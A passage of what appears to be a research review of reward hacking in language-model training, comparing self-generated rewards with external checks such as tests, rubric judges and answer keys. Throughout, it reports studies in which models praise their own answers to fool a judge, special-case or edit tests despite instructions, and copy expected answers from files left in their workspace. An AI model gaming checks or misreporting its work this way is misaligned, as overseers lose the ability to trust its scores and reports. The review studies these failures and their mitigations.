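Exact comparison with the same reference answers would have rejected all ten responses, so the weakness was in how the judge used them. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt reduced the 72B model's average false-positive rate on GSM8K from 87.6 percent to zero. Perhaps the judge had been solving the problem itself and then approving its own solution. On open-ended general questions, the same change lowered the rate only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent.

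Zhao and colleagues made the retrained judge by adding 20,000 examples to its training data, each the first sentence of a solution, labeled "no". It agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. But the tests used a fixed list of phrases, and a policy in training can search for new ones.

### Answers that claim to be good

A more elaborate exploit appeared in *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), where the judge scored responses against a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight $w_j$ that is negative for faults. If $g_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that criterion $j$ applies and 0 otherwise, the reward is

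$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\,g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

One policy first learned to imitate a stronger model's answers to science questions, which that model wrote with access to the rubric. During reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge, the policy increasingly described its responses as correct and complete. When asked to derive a probability distribution, it wrote that its answer covered the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria, and the judge gave it full marks.

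By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2 percent of this policy's responses. When the researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged responses with an instruction to give no credit for such claims, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The other responses kept their scores, so the flagged ones must have lost an average of about 0.57.

Before reinforcement learning, a second policy learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on drafts the policy had written itself. The search flagged only 1.7 percent of its responses, and its score hardly changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first policy had picked up some claims of compliance from the answers it imitated, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit. In a separate run, they no longer told the stronger model to maximise its score when it wrote those answers. The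 policy then found another exploit, writing outlines that earned credit without the content.

Optimisation can find such weaknesses even when no model's parameters change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes systems in which a language model rewrites an agent's instructions to get better scores from a judge. One rewrite made the agent fill its explanations with the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects.

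### Coding models and their tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding models cheat on tests. The researchers altered the tests in two standard benchmarks to contradict the written specification, for example by changing an expected output from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the specification. A program that follows it cannot pass the altered tests, so the pass rate is the cheating rate.

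GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks on real code repositories when one expected value in the tests was wrong, and 54 percent when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 percent. In the repository tasks with one wrong value, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the test, writing code that detects the test and returns the expected value. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, despite an instruction not to.

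Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them but not from special-casing them. In some cases, the wording of the prompt mattered even more. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 to 1 percent when the prompt told it to stop and report any faulty test. The looser prompts hadn't told the model what to do about a contradiction, so some of what the benchmark counts as cheating may be a bad guess about what the user wanted.

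Models from 2026 still look for shortcuts. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) found that they tried to use leaked solutions at rates of 55.5 to 91.0 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. Telling them to solve the task independently lowered the rates to between 0.9 and 14.2 percent. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the leaks, and nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui believes the models learned this in training environments that leaked answers, but he observed only finished models, so the study can't show where the behavior began. Its widest category of cheating also includes listing installed software, which a programmer might do for legitimate reasons.

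A shortcut also doesn't always work. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 responses from a coding model trained by reinforcement learning and found signs of hacking in 60, including 56 that had sample answers written into the program. Of the 60, 59 failed every hidden test.

### Agents that read the answer key

Wahi also describes agents that analysed commercial contracts and scored 47 out of 47. The agents could open files, and they found and copied the expected answers from the results of earlier evaluations left in their workspace. In a clean workspace without file tools, the same system scored 68.1 percent. On six sets of test cases, the agents with access always scored 100 percent, while scores without it ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 percent. The sets are small and the figures come from single runs, but rerunning an unchanged set usually moved the result by at most one case.

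A mistake in the answer key revealed that the agents were cheating. For one case, the key required them to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. An agent analysing the text honestly would not give that answer, yet the agents passed the case. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

### Comparing the two kinds of hack

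| Question | Self-generated reward | External check |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the flaw lie? | In the definition of the reward, which leaves out correctness | In a gap in the check, or in the policy's access to it |
| Does the reward for the same response change as the policy changes? | Usually | Only if the policy can alter the check |
| Does the exploit need knowledge of a checker? | No | Sometimes |
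| Does patching the checker help? | Seldom, because a new formula tends to bring a new exploit | Yes, against the flaw that the patch addresses |
| What do training curves show? | The reward nears its maximum while accuracy stalls or falls | The reward exceeds true performance, by a growing or a steady margin |
| Do more samples or judges reveal it? | Not more samples on one problem, but a comparison across problems can | New kinds of test do, and similar judges often don't |
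| What would an outside answer key reveal? | Wrong answers that earn full reward | The hack, if the policy hasn't seen the key and the key covers what the check missed |

A majority vote can work exactly as intended and still give full reward to a policy that answers 1 to every question. But when a test suite accepts a wrong program, somebody could in principle write the missing test. The distinction is less clear when the external check is a separate language model acting as a judge, because nobody can list every empty phrase it might accept.

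When a majority vote sets the reward, the same response can earn a different reward later in training. In the problem with eight answers, a rollout that ends in 15 would go from no reward to full reward if the majority moved from 12 to 15. A test suite gives the same program the same result at step 1 and at step 1,000. The models that edited their tests in ImpossibleBench are an exception, because editing the tests gave them the kind of influence over the reward that a self-judge has from the start.

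A policy can drift into always giving the same answer without any information about how the trainer counts votes. Special-casing a test requires some information about that test, which is why hiding the tests works so well. Other external hacks require much less information. The policy that learned to write "Solution" probably only had to produce a very short response by chance and earn a reward for it, and the policy that praised its own answers was never shown the rubric.

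*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) shows the value of patching in a controlled experiment. The model reads descriptions of trains and has to find the rule that determines which ones go east, such as "trains carrying red cars". A lenient checker tests only whether the proposed rule labels the given trains correctly, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains by name. A strict checker renames all the trains first, so a real rule still passes but a list of names fails. The researchers trained two copies of one model, changing only the checker. Midway through training, the copy trained with the lenient checker began to score higher on the lenient check than on the strict one, and the gap kept widening. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with the strict checker.

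Certainty rewards offer no comparable repair. Correcting for length replaced one exploit with another, and every version of the formula still pays for confidence.

Better checks don't always produce better models, however. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python problems. One earned its reward from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a newer set with about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions differed by only 0.20 points on held-out problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75.

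The training curves in that experiment also didn't look like those of a collapse. About the same share of rewarded programs were wrong from the first steps onward, so the reward was too high by a steady amount. Helff and colleagues saw a gap that grew gradually, and the policy that wrote "Solution" showed a sudden drop in response length. External hacks therefore have no typical curve. The rise and fall is more regular with self-generated rewards, but in both cases the reward curve alone looks like success.

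Drawing more samples from a policy that always answers 1 only produces more 1s, though a trainer can still notice the problem by comparing its answers to unrelated questions. With a separate judge, asking the judge again is an unreliable defence. When Zhao and colleagues had judges reason first and then took a vote of five verdicts, the average false-positive rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent for the 72B model but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for the 7B model. They changed two things at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of voting. Judges from other model families can also share a judge's mistakes, as they did in the self-grading experiments.

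Different tests are more informative, and a trainer can run them before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. The counts predicted which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) also checks reward programs for defects before training. Checking in advance would help less with a majority vote, because the vote often works well at first and its worst errors appear only during training.

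If the trainer has an answer key, comparing answers against it immediately shows that a model is giving the same answer to every question. This comparison did not expose the contract agents, who passed an external check by reading the key. Their answers matched it, and only an error in the key revealed what they had done.

### The argument that external checks don't weaken

He et al. argue that external rewards avoid the limit on self-generated ones because documents and computation supply new information, whereas a self-generated reward can't consistently push a model beyond what it already knows. They add that the quality of an external reward doesn't degrade, since "a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves".

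The first reason is sound but limited. A test can reject an answer that the model confidently prefers. The second reason depends on treating the checker and the accuracy of its rewards as the same thing. A compiler stays the same, but the accuracy of its rewards also depends on which responses the policy produces for it to check.

Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, and the policy is right with probability $a$. Then the share of rewarded programs that are wrong is

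$$\frac{(1-a)f}{a+(1-a)f}.$$

If $a = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$, about 5 percent of the rewarded programs are wrong. If the policy shifts its wrong attempts towards the kinds that pass, until $f$ reaches 0.6, that share rises to 37.5 percent. The false-positive rate $f$ can rise while the test suite stays fixed because it is an average over the wrong answers that a particular policy gives.

Some real test suites accept wrong solutions, which a policy can exploit. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan of two public collections of coding tasks, in which 25 to 28.5 percent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Tests can also be too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a set of tasks for training software agents, and found that 55 percent of the tasks it judged had a test that rejects correct fixes. A policy can't exploit such a test, but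 it loses reward for good work. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks.

Answer keys can also be wrong. In one of Wahi's systems, an import error labelled some clauses as compliant that human reviewers had called violations. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses lost points for it, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

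It is less certain that a policy will learn to exploit the gaps. This happened in the train experiment but not in Zhang's. One likely reason is that naming the eastbound trains earns reward on every problem, so a policy that learns the trick on one problem can use it on all the others, while Zhang's gaps were mostly specific to one problem. In the largest category of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. The runs were also short and the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models might still learn to exploit such gaps.

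Some evidence suggests that models exploit checkers more often at higher reasoning effort. On the train problems, Helff and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all the models they tested, 458 of 498 shortcuts came from the harder half of the problems. A fixed checker can therefore become less adequate as people apply models to harder problems and give them more time.

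The argument by He and colleagues is much stronger for a formal proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs unless it has a bug. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express what its author meant. The argument is weakest for language models that act as judges.

### Influence over the reward, or independence of its errors

The distinction between self-generated and external rewards might rest on either of two properties. One is *influence*, or whether training can change the reward that a given response would earn. The other is *independence*, or whether the reward's errors are unrelated to anything the policy can learn to do. A majority vote late in training is open to influence and lacks independence, while random noise is the reverse. These two cases therefore can't separate the properties, but hybrid rewards can.

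| Reward | Can training change the reward for a given response? | Do the errors follow a pattern that works on many problems? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels with random errors | No | No | Slower progress in the right direction |
| Incomplete tests in Zhang's experiment | No | Hardly | Inflated reward, almost no effect on held-out problems |
| Majority labels from a frozen model | No | Hardly | Stable training that preserves old mistakes |
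| Majority vote early in training | Yes | Hardly | Accuracy rises |
| Frozen copy of the policy as judge | No | Yes | Acceptance rises, accuracy stays flat |
| Majority vote at collapse | Yes | Yes | Accuracy collapses |

The policy's influence over its reward doesn't fully explain the hacking, because the policy fooled the frozen judge even though training couldn't change any of the judge's verdicts. Early majority voting, by contrast, gave the policy a great deal of influence, but the errors were mostly unrelated.

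Experiments with external checks also suggest that the pattern of errors matters. According to Zhang's summary, Egashira and colleagues found that systematic false positives in controlled arithmetic tasks led to anything from a plateau to a collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors and not on their overall rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, by contrast, reports little loss with up to 15 percent random errors. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised a coding model whenever a monitor flagged a suspected hack. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes worked as well as or better than real ones that were equally or more accurate at the start.

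The policy's influence over its labels still matters. Majority labels from a frozen model and from the current policy contain the same errors at the first step, but only the current policy's labels can change with training. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the runs that collapsed were the ones using the current policy's labels. Plausibly, shared errors cause the harm, and influence lets errors that were unrelated at first become shared, as when the policy starts giving the same answer to every question.

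This also explains why distance from the policy is only a rough guide. If a distant check's errors follow a simple pattern, as with the lenient checker of train rules, a policy that comes across the pattern will learn it, while a close check can be safe for a while if its errors are scattered. But the table compares different models, tasks and lengths of training, and none of these studies varied influence and independence separately within one experiment. A direct test would train the same policy with frozen and continually updated judges, some related to the policy and some not, and measure how similar the judges' errors become across problems.
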